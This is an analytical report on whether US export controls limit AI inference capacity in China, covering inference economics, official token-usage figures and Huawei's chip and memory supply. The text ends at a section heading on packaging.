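# Inference computing limits on mass AI deployment in China under US export controls

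## What does it take to run AI models for hundreds of millions of users?

AI models need computing power for both training and inference. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both depend on specialised chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted which advanced chips and chipmaking equipment companies in China can buy. The best-known question about these export controls is whether Chinese laboratories can still train models as good as the leading American ones. In *Ban the H20* (2025), Somala criticised US policy for concentrating on training hardware and overlooking inference. Inference capacity determines how many people in China can use AI on a given day, how well it works for them and what they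 pay.

### Training and inference

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The cost of inference, which means running the model to answer requests, grows with the number of users and requests, and with the length of each request.

Inference also has to be fast. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) contrast training, which takes weeks, with live requests, which need a response in seconds or less. Operators can't pause a chatbot overnight as they can a training run.

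Inference is easier to distribute than training because requests are independent of one another. An operator can spread them over many separate clusters, including clusters too small or too scattered to train a frontier model. Somala counted this as an advantage for China, where companies stockpiled chips in 2023 and then left many of them underused.

Training AI models and running them compete for the same hardware, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to decide how many to use for serving customers. The boundary between the two jobs has blurred, because developers now run existing models at length to generate training data for the next ones.

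### One request, step by step

AI models process text as tokens, each often a word or part of a word. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 11.7 million requests from a platform at the Chinese company Ant Group. The platform uses more than 10,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) to run AI agents that write code, analyse data and do office work. The median request contained 70,026 tokens of input and produced 188 tokens of output.

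In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel and computes intermediate results for each one, known as keys and values. The server stores these in the KV cache because the model uses them again when generating later tokens. In the second stage, called decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on those before it. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and the whole KV cache from memory again.

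A server can keep the KV cache after sending an answer. If the next request opens with the same text, the model skips that part of prefill. For the median request on Ant's platform, 98.1% of the input was already in the cache, which would leave about 1,300 of 70,000 tokens to process. This share is unusually high because agents resend the same growing history at every step. *Adaptive Context Parallelism for Production LLM Serving* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that cached text covered between about 35% and 55% of input tokens over a day on a production service at Alibaba. Prices reflect this saving. According to *Models & Pricing* from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, a million input tokens for its V4 Flash model cost $0.44 at peak hours if the model has to process them and $0.014 if they are in the cache.

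### Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth

Prefill and decode strain different parts of a chip. During prefill the chip fetches a parameter once and applies it to thousands of tokens. During decode it fetches the same parameter and applies it to a single token per conversation. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use a standard rule, the roofline model, to show what follows:

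achievable speed = min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth (how much data it can move between memory and processor each second), and I is the number of operations the job performs per byte fetched. The Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip now used as a standard of comparison, can perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and move about 3.4 trillion bytes a second, so it needs roughly 300 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Prefill on a long input easily reaches that level, but decode for one conversation performs only about one operation per byte, because each two-byte parameter is used for one multiplication and one addition. The arithmetic units are therefore idle nearly all the time while data is fetched from memory.

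Operators reduce the waste by batching, which means decoding many conversations together so that each fetch of the parameters serves all of them. Memory limits the batch size, because each conversation needs its own KV cache. Patel and Singh put the parameters of Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model, at 16 GB, and its KV cache at 0.54 GB for a conversation of 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB for one of 128,000 (longer than the original model accepts, but useful for showing how the cache scales). The table gives the best possible decode speed on one 80 GB H100, assuming that fetching data is the only limit.

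| Conversations in the batch | Data fetched per step | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4,000 tokens | 17 GB | 206 | 206 |
| 100 of 4,000 tokens | 70 GB | 49 | 4,900 |
| 3 of 128,000 tokens | 68 GB | 50 | 150 |

Batching multiplies the chip's output by 24 but cuts each user's speed to a quarter. Long conversations remove almost all of that gain, because only three fit in memory at once. Real services run far larger models spread over many chips, but they face the same trade-off.

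Decode is usually limited by memory bandwidth and prefill by arithmetic, but *SPAD*, a 2025 paper on chip design, notes that very large batches push decode towards the arithmetic limit, while very short or very long inputs push prefill towards the bandwidth limit. The gap between the two is still usually wide. In Alibaba's Qwen3 model, decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill, according to *FengHuang* (2025).

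The number of users is a poor guide to how many chips a service needs. In the Alibaba trace, only 4% to 8% of requests had more than 32,000 input tokens, but these requests accounted for 32% to 54% of all input tokens. A country where hundreds of millions of people ask short questions might need less computing power than one where a few million run agents all day.

### Capacity for the busiest hour

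Operators cannot store unused computing power for later, so they need enough chips to handle the busiest periods. The request rate at Alibaba more than tripled between the quietest and busiest periods of the day. In the traffic that *ROSE* (2026) describes, the busiest minute had 1.7 times the 24-hour average. A fleet with just enough capacity for that peak would have an average load of at most 59%, and operators usually keep a further reserve because live services promise quick answers. *ROSE* also replayed a day of real requests on eight Nvidia H800s and found that the chips' arithmetic units were in use only 18.9% of the time on average. This test used one small model on one small set of machines, so it shows how much capacity can go unused but is weak evidence about the typical Chinese service.

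Spare capacity is hard to measure from outside because a chip can show high utilisation and still have room for many more users. On weekday nights, requests to Ant's platform fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but GPU utilisation fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%. Batching probably explains part of the difference, since a chip has to fetch the full set of parameters whether it is serving five conversations or fifty.

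Providers can use lower prices to shift less urgent work to off-peak hours. DeepSeek charges half as much outside its peak hours, which are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time on weekdays. This can move jobs such as document processing to the night, but it doesn't help with requests that users need answered during peak hours.

### What is in an AI chip, and how to count chips

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic. Beside it sits high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory dies stacked on top of one another, and both rest on an interposer, a base layer with thousands of fine wires that connect them. The stacking and the short wires make HBM fast. Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack of a recent type moves about 1,640 GB a second, against 51 GB for an ordinary server memory module. Even so, memory has fallen behind logic. They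 calculate that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs, measured on 64-bit numbers, rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by that of an H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. TPP, the measure in US export rules, is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the size in bits of the numbers it processes.

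H100-equivalents don't account for memory, which matters a great deal for decode. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with earlier export rules. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), an account of running a DeepSeek model on H20s at Ant Group, lists the chip's speed as 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, against 1,979 trillion for the H800, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. An H20 therefore counts as 0.15 of an H100-equivalent. But it has more memory than an H100 and moves data faster, at 4.0 terabytes a second against 3.4, and Somala put its peak output of tokens at 20% above the H100's on some inference work. Huawei has designed two versions of its newest Ascend chip with the same logic, and they count as the same number of H100-equivalents even though one has two and a half times the memory bandwidth of the other.

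A count of H100-equivalents also leaves out networking and software. A large model spans many chips, which must exchange small messages at every step of decode, so a slow connection delays them all. Software determines how much of the chips' theoretical speed an operator gets in practice, and Epoch AI considers Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's. H100-equivalents are still the best common unit available for national totals. They measure capacity for training and prefill fairly well, but capacity for decode only roughly.

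### What the controls restrict

US controls on China cover three things:

- **Finished chips.** The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, as Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported for the Associated Press, and it licenses some others under conditions.
- **The means of making chips.** It restricts exports of HBM and of advanced chipmaking tools, above all the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.
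- **Remote access.** Since 19 November 2026 suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, according to the law firm's alert Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026); that is the arithmetic capacity of about 760 H100s.

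### When a limit binds

These rules limit the use of AI only if they are binding, which means that relaxing them, with everything else held fixed, would change how much AI people use. Suppose a company has logic dies for 100 chips but HBM for only 60. Memory is the binding constraint, because the company could build more chips with more HBM but not with more logic dies. Once it has HBM for 100 chips, the logic dies start to bind. Epoch AI uses the term in this sense when it calls HBM the binding constraint on Huawei's production in 2026, and it expects the weakness of Huawei's individual chips to become the main limit from about 2028. A claim that a constraint binds therefore needs an outcome and a date, and it is also useful to know how far the constraint could be relaxed before another took its place.

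Export controls limit the everyday use of AI in China only if two conditions hold. First, a shortage of chips must be limiting AI services, so that a company with more chips would serve its users differently. Second, the controls must be reducing the supply of chips, so that more would arrive without them. The first condition could fail if a service lacks electricity or paying customers. The second could fail if chip buyers lack money or the world's factories have already sold their output to others. Ma and Patterson, for example, describe a global shortage of mainstream memory and a surge in memory prices in 2026, which they attribute to unexpected demand.

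An operator with too few chips can respond to the shortage in several ways. It can serve fewer users by closing registration or capping requests. It can give everyone slower or weaker service, with longer waits, a smaller model or less room for long documents. Or it can raise prices until some customers leave. Operators can substitute one of these measures for another, so a steady number of users is weak evidence that chips are plentiful.

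Each sign could also have explanations other than scarce chips. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reported that DeepSeek raised its price in August 2026 from $0.28 to $1.32 per million tokens at peak hours. Scarce chips could explain the increase, but so could a wish for profit or a better product. DeepSeek (2026) announced the new rates together with a stronger model and presented the off-peak discount as a way to help with scheduling.

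To assess the effect of the export controls, we need to ask what would change if the United States relaxed them. Would Chinese AI services reach more people, answer faster, use better models, or charge less? And would relaxing the controls affect these services as much as it would affect the training of frontier models?

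## How fast is China's demand for AI inference growing?

The number of tokens that AI models process each day is the closest thing China has to an official measure of demand for inference. The series comes from the National Data Administration, the government's data policy agency. *China’s Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* (Zhu, 2026) reports the agency's figures for the start of 2024, the end of 2025 and March 2026. *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (CnTechPost, 2026) adds a figure for the start of 2025, and the technology news site TechNode adds one for the middle of that year. The figure for June 2026 comes from a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, which appeared in August in *China's daily token calls exceed 500 trillion* (Securities Times, 2026).

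| Date | Tokens a day | Growth since the previous figure | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 100 billion | | |
| Start of 2025 | over 1 trillion | 10-fold in 12 months | 3.6 months |
| End of June 2025 | over 30 trillion | 30-fold in 6 months | 1.2 months |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | 3.3-fold in 6 months | 3.5 months |
| March 2026 | over 140 trillion | 1.4-fold in 3 months | 6.2 months |
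| June 2026 | over 500 trillion | 3.6-fold in 3 months | 1.6 months |

Most of these figures are minimums, so the doubling times are rough, but growth seems to have slowed sharply in early 2026 and then sped up again. At the January to March pace, the total would have reached about 200 trillion in June instead of 500 trillion.

No figure published since then clearly extends the series. In October a Tencent executive said the total for July was more than 500 trillion tokens a day, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China’s 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026). Growth at the spring's pace would have brought July's figure to about 770 trillion, so either growth slowed or the executive was repeating the June figure. *A Vast AI Ecosystem Opened by Small Tokens* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua on 5 December, referred only to a scale of 100 trillion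 a day.

### What the official series counts

None of these reports defines token usage. The Chinese term translates as "token calls", which suggests a count of all tokens in requests to models and in their responses. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) describes the figure as total processing by models, not the number of users. It is unclear whether the count includes companies' internal use of their own models or tokens that Chinese companies sell abroad. It is also unclear how images and video are counted, since a service has to choose how many tokens to assign to a second of video.

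Reported token totals depend most on whether companies count cached input. Leaving out cached tokens would make the median request on Ant Group's agent platform look 46 times smaller, so two companies with identical traffic could report totals that differ by more than a factor of ten.

Officials are still working on common standards. *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape* (Jamestown Foundation, 2026) reported that national standards for tokens were under discussion in June 2026, and in December Xinhua described standards for metering and billing as work in progress.

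The Administration's total for 2025 is also hard to reconcile with its daily figures. CnTechPost puts the total at 21.1 quadrillion tokens, an average of 58 trillion a day. If daily use rose in a straight line from 1 trillion to 30 trillion in the first half of the year, those six months would account for 2.8 quadrillion tokens. The remaining 18.3 quadrillion would require an average of 99 trillion a day from July to December, but the daily figures rise from 30 trillion to 100 trillion over that period. The annual total and the daily figures probably measure different things, although use could have jumped to 100 trillion in July and then stopped growing.

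### The jump from 140 trillion to 500 trillion

The 500 trillion figure is less well sourced than the earlier ones. CCTV did not name an agency as its source or mention a change of definition. People's Daily's *As of June, China's daily token calls have exceeded 500 trillion* (2026) repeated the number in September, also without a source. The Administration itself seems to have kept its March figure. Its director, Liu Liehong, described demand as explosive two days after CCTV's report, but TMTPost's *National Data Administration: demand for tokens is growing explosively* (2026), which covers his remarks, includes no new total. A government-compiled blue book on China's internet, which drew on the Administration's data and was published in November, still used 140 trillion for March, according to *Libro azul de Wuzhen* (2026).

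Figures from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, provide an independent check. ByteDance uses the name Doubao for both its chatbot and the models behind it, which its cloud business, Volcano Engine, also sells to other companies. On 2 April 2026, Volcano Engine put Doubao's use at more than 120 trillion tokens a day (Cheng, 2026, *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens*). The state broadcaster CGTN gives the same number for March. By June, use had reached 180 trillion, more than ten times the level a year earlier, according to TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026). Subtracting Doubao from the national figures leaves the following amounts for all other models, in trillions of tokens a day.

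| Month | China | Doubao | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over 30 | under 18 | about 12 or more |
| March 2026 | over 140 | over 120 | about 20 |
| June 2026 | over 500 | 180 | about 320 |

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek and all other providers besides Doubao would together have had about 14% of the national total in March and 64% three months later. They would have grown 16-fold while Doubao grew by half. The date of the Doubao figure doesn't explain this jump. CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) gave a lower figure in late March, but if Doubao's total was 100 trillion, the others would still have grown eightfold.

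Some of that growth was probably real. Tencent said its Hunyuan 3 model drew 68 times as many token calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2, according to TechNode. The chairman of a data company in Guizhou told Xing (2026), a reporter for China City News, that the company's daily token calls had risen from under 3 billion at the start of the year to between 40 and 50 billion. But a new model's first week tends to overstate growth, and the Guizhou company accounts for only about 0.01% of the national total.

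A difference in coverage seems the better explanation for most of the jump. Either the June count included uses that the March count missed, or ByteDance counts tokens that the Administration left out in March, such as those from internal or overseas use. The second possibility would also help explain why *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, an article from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE), concluded that China's big cloud platforms, including ByteDance, fall far short of 140 trillion tokens combined. That conclusion cannot be right if Doubao's 120 trillion belongs in the same total. There is no proof that the definition changed, but calculating a growth rate from the March and June figures would be unwise.

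Doubao's own figures are a better guide to the pace. Its models processed 12.7 trillion tokens a day in March 2025 and more than 30 trillion in September, according to KrASIA's *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (2025). Together with the 2026 figures, this implies that usage doubled every three to five months and grew roughly tenfold a year. ByteDance benefits from reporting large numbers and may have changed how it counts tokens. Doubao may also be growing faster or slower than its rivals. The research firm IDC estimates that Volcano Engine had 49.2% of token processing in China's cloud market in the first half of 2025, so its growth reflects much of the market but not all of it.

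### Why agents use so many tokens

Much of the growth comes from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task. In a chat, a person asks a question and reads the answer, but an agent fixing a bug has to search the code, open files, make a change, run tests and try again if they fail. The model retains nothing between calls, so the agent sends the whole history with each one.

Take a chatbot question of 200 tokens with an answer of 500, and compare it with a coding task of 40 steps. The agent begins with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step the model writes 200 tokens, such as a command to run a test, and the computer returns 1,300 tokens of results, so the history grows by 1,500 tokens a step. These numbers are illustrative. If C is the starting text, a the amount added at each step and n the number of steps, then:

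total input = n × C + a × n(n − 1)/2

| | Chat answer | Coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 1 | 40 |
| Input tokens | 200 | 1,570,000 |
| Input tokens already in the cache | 0 | 1,509,300 |
| Output tokens | 500 | 8,000 |
| All tokens | 700 | 1,578,000 |
| Tokens that the model reads for the first time or writes | 700 | 68,700 |

The coding task uses about 2,250 times as many tokens as the chat answer, but involves only about 100 times as much new text. Most of the tokens come from rereading, which grows with the square of the number of steps. A task of 80 steps would need 3.5 times as much input as one of 40.

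The difference in computing load probably lies between those two ratios, because cached text skips prefill but still takes up memory and bandwidth during decode. A service that doubles its token count by rereading more cached text needs more capacity, but much less than twice as much.

Published estimates of the multiplier vary widely. CGTN puts coding agents at 10 to 50 times the tokens of a standard chat, and the Jamestown Foundation's article cites an estimate of 10 to 100 times from CITIC, a Chinese financial group. Zheng Weimin, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said in Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026) that an agent planning a three-day business trip and booking the flights and hotels might use 10, 100 or even 1,000 times as many tokens as a simple question. None of these estimates comes with a published measurement, and the multiplier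 depends heavily on the length of the task.

The gap already matters to ordinary customers. China Telecom sells a monthly plan of 10 million tokens for 9.9 yuan, according to People's Daily (2026). That is enough for about 14,000 of the chat answers in the example, or six of the coding tasks.

Agents spread quickly in spring 2026, when the open-source agent OpenClaw became a craze and users left it running continuously on their own devices. Technology companies held workshops to help people install it, and Tencent made it available through WeChat, a messaging app with more than a billion monthly users (Gordon, 2026, *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*). The spread of agents is the best argument that growth in demand really accelerated between March and June, although it should also have shown up in Doubao's figures.

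Video also adds to the total. Gordon reported that Chinese platforms launched about 470 new short dramas a day in January 2026, as AI tools cut the cost of making one to about a tenth of the usual amount. An industry analyst quoted in *Libro azul de Wuzhen* said that an AI-made drama can take far more tokens than a written article.

Computing capacity and electricity use have grown much more slowly than tokens. China's AI computing capacity rose by 177% in the year to June 2026, according to industry ministry data in Xinhua's *China's Token Economy Emerges as a New Growth Engine* (2026), while Doubao's tokens rose more than tenfold. Electricity use by internet data services rose by just over 40% on the year, according to National Business Daily's *Daily token calls nationwide grow a thousandfold* (2026). The capacity also serves training, and the electricity figure includes ordinary websites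 and storage, so neither can be compared directly with tokens. More efficient models also account for some of the difference, but a tenfold rise in tokens clearly hasn't required ten times the hardware.

### How many people and companies use AI

More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI at the end of June 2026, according to a China Internet Network Information Center count reported in *Libro azul de Wuzhen*. Divided among them, national token use was about 200,000 tokens per person per day in March and about 700,000 in June. At 700 tokens per exchange, the June figure would mean 1,000 exchanges per person per day. That is too many for ordinary chatting, so most tokens must come from agents, software that calls models automatically, and media.

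ByteDance's chatbot had 100 million daily users over the Chinese New Year holiday in February 2026, according to Gordon. If those users had generated all of Doubao's traffic in March, each would have used about 1.2 million tokens a day. A rise in tokens may therefore reflect heavier use by a small group of developers and businesses, with no change in the number of people who use AI.

Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, has proposed counting the agents active each day instead. IDC expected 79.4 million of them worldwide in 2026, up from 28.6 million in 2025, Global Times reported. This comes closer to measuring adoption, but an agent that sorts email for a minute counts the same as one that writes software all day.

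There is less data on companies. In July 2026 the industry ministry said that more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan were using AI, according to Xinhua. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026), which appears to cover the same briefing, applies the 30% to large and medium-sized enterprises in general. In either case, the figure doesn't measure how much these companies use AI. A factory that uses a camera system to spot defects may count as an adopter even if it never uses a language model.

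### The AI Plus initiative

Government policy is meant to raise these numbers quickly. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the main policy document for AI Plus, an initiative to spread AI through the economy, public services and government. It sets targets for the penetration rate of applications such as AI agents and a new generation of smart devices, which should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets cover how widely people and organisations use AI, but not how much they use it. They also include devices, some of which run small models on their own chips and put no load on data centres. The ministry's 30% for manufacturers therefore does not measure progress towards the 70% target.

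AI Plus adds demand for inference mainly through plans for particular industries and financial support from local governments. The industry ministry's software plan calls for AI coding tools, agent software and the sale of models as a service, according to People's Daily. Coding agents use so many tokens that this plan could raise demand far more than the number of adopters would suggest. Local governments offer small businesses token vouchers and loans for buying tokens, Xinhua reported, and some subsidise "one-person companies", entrepreneurs who build a business around agents.

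It is uncertain how much demand the policy has created, because some companies would have bought tokens without the subsidy and some may meet an adoption target with very light use. Consumers have also begun to pay without a government voucher. Tokens were on sale for the first time in the November 2026 "Double 11" shopping festival, at discounts of up to 50%. *Tokens join China's Double 11 for first time* (Wang and Ma, 2026) cites one Beijing worker who said they spent 200 yuan on them. This is a single anecdote about a promotion, but it fits the wider shift from free trials to paid use.

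### Comparison with the United States

The United States has no comparable national total, only counts from individual companies. SUFE's article gives about 14 trillion tokens a day for Google's Gemini models in the last quarter of 2025, about 8.6 trillion a day for OpenAI in October 2025, and more than 500 trillion for Microsoft over the first half of 2025, or about 2.8 trillion a day. Each is far below the 100 trillion a day that China reported for the end of 2025.

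The gap arises partly because the figures count different things. Google's figure covers only requests through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call a model, so it excludes Gemini use in Google's own products. China's total appears to include consumer apps, since it could hardly exceed Doubao's otherwise. Microsoft's figure is a six-month average and doesn't show the level at the end of that period. A total for the three companies also omits Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and many others, and could count some requests twice if one company runs another's models. When use grows tenfold in a year, comparing figures from dates just three months apart changes the ratio by a factor of about 1.8.

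The same conversation can also produce a different token count depending on the model. Chinese text takes 11% to 64% more tokens than English on Claude and GPT models, according to CGTN, while Qwen and DeepSeek encode Chinese more compactly.

Reports that China has overtaken the United States often rely on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies. Xinhua noted that Chinese models led American ones there for 13 consecutive weeks to late July 2026. But OpenRouter handled only about 3 trillion tokens a day by SUFE's estimate, roughly 2% of China's March total, and many developers who choose Chinese models there live outside China.

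## How many AI chips can Huawei and other Chinese firms make?

Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend processors in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Together, they will match the arithmetic speed of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship that year. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's production more than difficulty making the processors themselves, although US export controls affect both.

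An Ascend chip combines parts from several factories. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, prints the logic dies on silicon wafers, and a memory company makes the HBM stacks. A packaging plant then mounts two logic dies and the memory in a single package. Some units fail at each stage, and the part in shortest supply limits how many chips can be finished.

### Logic dies

Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC uses older machines that can't print the finest lines in one pass. It has to expose the same layer several times, which takes longer, costs more and makes errors more likely. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half the density that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC achieves for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects the controls to keep SMIC at the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process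 or worse until at least the end of the decade.

The controls have done less to limit the number of wafers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Japan and the Netherlands matched new US rules on chipmaking tools about six months late or not at all. Chinese companies used the delay to order years' worth of equipment. The Dutch company ASML could also still sell China a lithography machine capable of 7-nanometre production. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and forecast 60,000 in 2026.

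Many of the dies on each wafer don't work. The share that do is called the yield, and a simple formula relates it to the size of the die:

Y = exp(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. The formula assumes that defects fall at random and that any defect ruins a die, so large dies fail more often. Huawei's main chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm² each. The table compares them at an illustrative 0.15 defects per square centimetre.

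| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each logic die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies on a 300 mm wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 37% | 55% |
| Working dies per wafer | 30 | 79 |
| Chips per wafer, before packaging losses | 15 | 39 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 12 | 20 |

A single 950 is slower than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides about 70% more computing power, which is probably why Huawei shrank the dies. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire suggested that the drop in performance per chip could mean SMIC was struggling to make advanced AI chips at all, and that TSMC might have made nearly all the earlier Ascends. Both explanations could be true, since a factory with poor yields on large dies has a good reason to switch to smaller ones.

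SMIC's defect density is uncertain, and outside estimates of its yield range from about 35% to 65%. A 35% yield on a 665 mm² die would imply 0.16 defects per cm² and a 53% yield on a 400 mm² die. A 40% yield would imply 0.14 defects per cm² and 58% on the smaller die, and a 65% yield would imply 0.06 and 77%. Epoch AI gives a more pessimistic example: if 70% of Huawei's small phone processors work, the same defect density would yield only 12% on an 800 mm² die. By the same formula, a 910C die would yield about 18%.

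SMIC could probably make enough logic dies even with poor yields. At 0.15 defects per square centimetre, and with one package in five failing, the 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate would need about 6,000 wafers a month, a tenth of the capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026. Doubling the defect density would raise that to about 13,000 wafers, still less than a quarter of the forecast capacity. SMIC also makes phone processors, which have smaller dies and better yields and so make more commercial sense. It therefore can't give all its wafers to Huawei's AI chips, but it has considerable room to shift production towards them.

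Huawei also had a stock of foreign dies. Patel and colleagues found that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei in violation of US export controls, and that these dies went into much of Huawei's production through 2024 and 2025. In September 2025, they expected the stock to run out within nine months.

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM starts as ordinary DRAM memory dies. The manufacturer etches tiny vertical holes through each die, fills them with metal to carry signals and power, and stacks the dies. A fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack. If each layer has a 95% chance of surviving, 66% of eight-layer stacks will work, but that share falls to 27% if the chance is 85%.

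China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is still at an early stage in making high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By August 2026 it had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites an October Reuters report that CXMT planned to start regular production within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E chips worked. At SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, around 70% work, so CXMT would need roughly two to three and a half times as many wafers to match SK Hynix's output. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an Ascend chip, so wafers that CXMT starts in December 2026 would reach AI services around May 2027 at the earliest.

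US rules limit this supply by restricting both HBM sales and the tools for making HBM. The United States announced its controls on HBM sales on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. China accumulated 13 million stacks in total, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips before packaging losses.

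Epoch AI estimates how much of this memory was left at the start of 2026:

1. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used some of this memory in about 300,000 older Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. That comes to 6.1 million stacks in working chips.
3. One package in five fails, so Huawei consumed about 7.6 million stacks to make them.
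4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would make about 280,000 more 910Cs after the same losses.

Epoch AI raises the figure to 430,000 910Cs because HBM that reached Huawei illegally in 2025 let it use less of its stockpile that year. Making that many would leave Huawei with no stockpile for 2027.

The controls on tools for making HBM have more gaps. Epoch AI's list of restricted equipment includes the machines that fill the vertical holes with metal. But the restrictions on machines that etch the holes cover the American supplier Lam Research and not its Japanese rival Tokyo Electron. CXMT also stockpiled tools in 2024, and Patel and colleagues thought it could use older, slower bonding machines instead of restricted ones at little extra cost.

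It is hard to tell how much of CXMT's low yield comes from these controls. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, links the company's decision to a memory shortage in China and restrictions on imports of critical equipment. But any company making HBM3E for the first time would probably have low yields at first, even with the best tools. The controls on HBM sales have a much clearer effect, because they cut Huawei off from suppliers that could already make the memory in volume.

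### Smuggled memory

Some foreign HBM still reaches China. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by The Information into one route, which exploits a gap in the December 2024 rule. The rule bans exports of HBM on its own, but whether it restricts a finished package depends on the processor's performance. Smugglers therefore get HBM bonded to processors too weak to be useful in data centres. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and discard the processors. Many stacks crack or warp in the process.

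A broker in Shenzhen said a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000 in November 2026, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The account relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules.

Higher prices would also lower Epoch AI's estimate of how much memory smugglers bring in. Epoch AI converts unusual rises in the revenue of two memory distributors into memory at $15 per gigabyte, or $360 for a 24 GB stack. If the distributors now charge close to the Shenzhen price, the same revenue represents only about a tenth as much memory. But the distributors may charge much less than a street broker, and smugglers may have other routes. Epoch AI calls this part of its model highly speculative.

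Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM and told customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, according to the same investigation. Huawei would have little reason to ask customers for memory if it had no logic dies to go with it. If the report is right, it is good evidence that Huawei runs short of memory before it runs short of logic dies.

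Prices also support this. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) gives these figures for September, citing people familiar with the negotiations.

| Chip | Earlier price in yuan | Price in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | roughly 170,000 to 210,000 in July, depending on contract terms | over 250,000 |
| Ascend 910C | about 90,000 at the start of the year | over 110,000 |
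| Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 at the start of the year | over 80,000 |

The 950PR probably contains no HBM, yet its price rose by about a third. The memory shortage, which also affects buyers outside China, may explain this, in which case part of the increase would have happened without export controls. Customers may also have bought 950PRs because they couldn't get better chips. But Chinese buyers pay a further premium for HBM, which typically costs several times as much on the grey market as it does outside China, according to the people who spoke to Reuters.

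### Packaging

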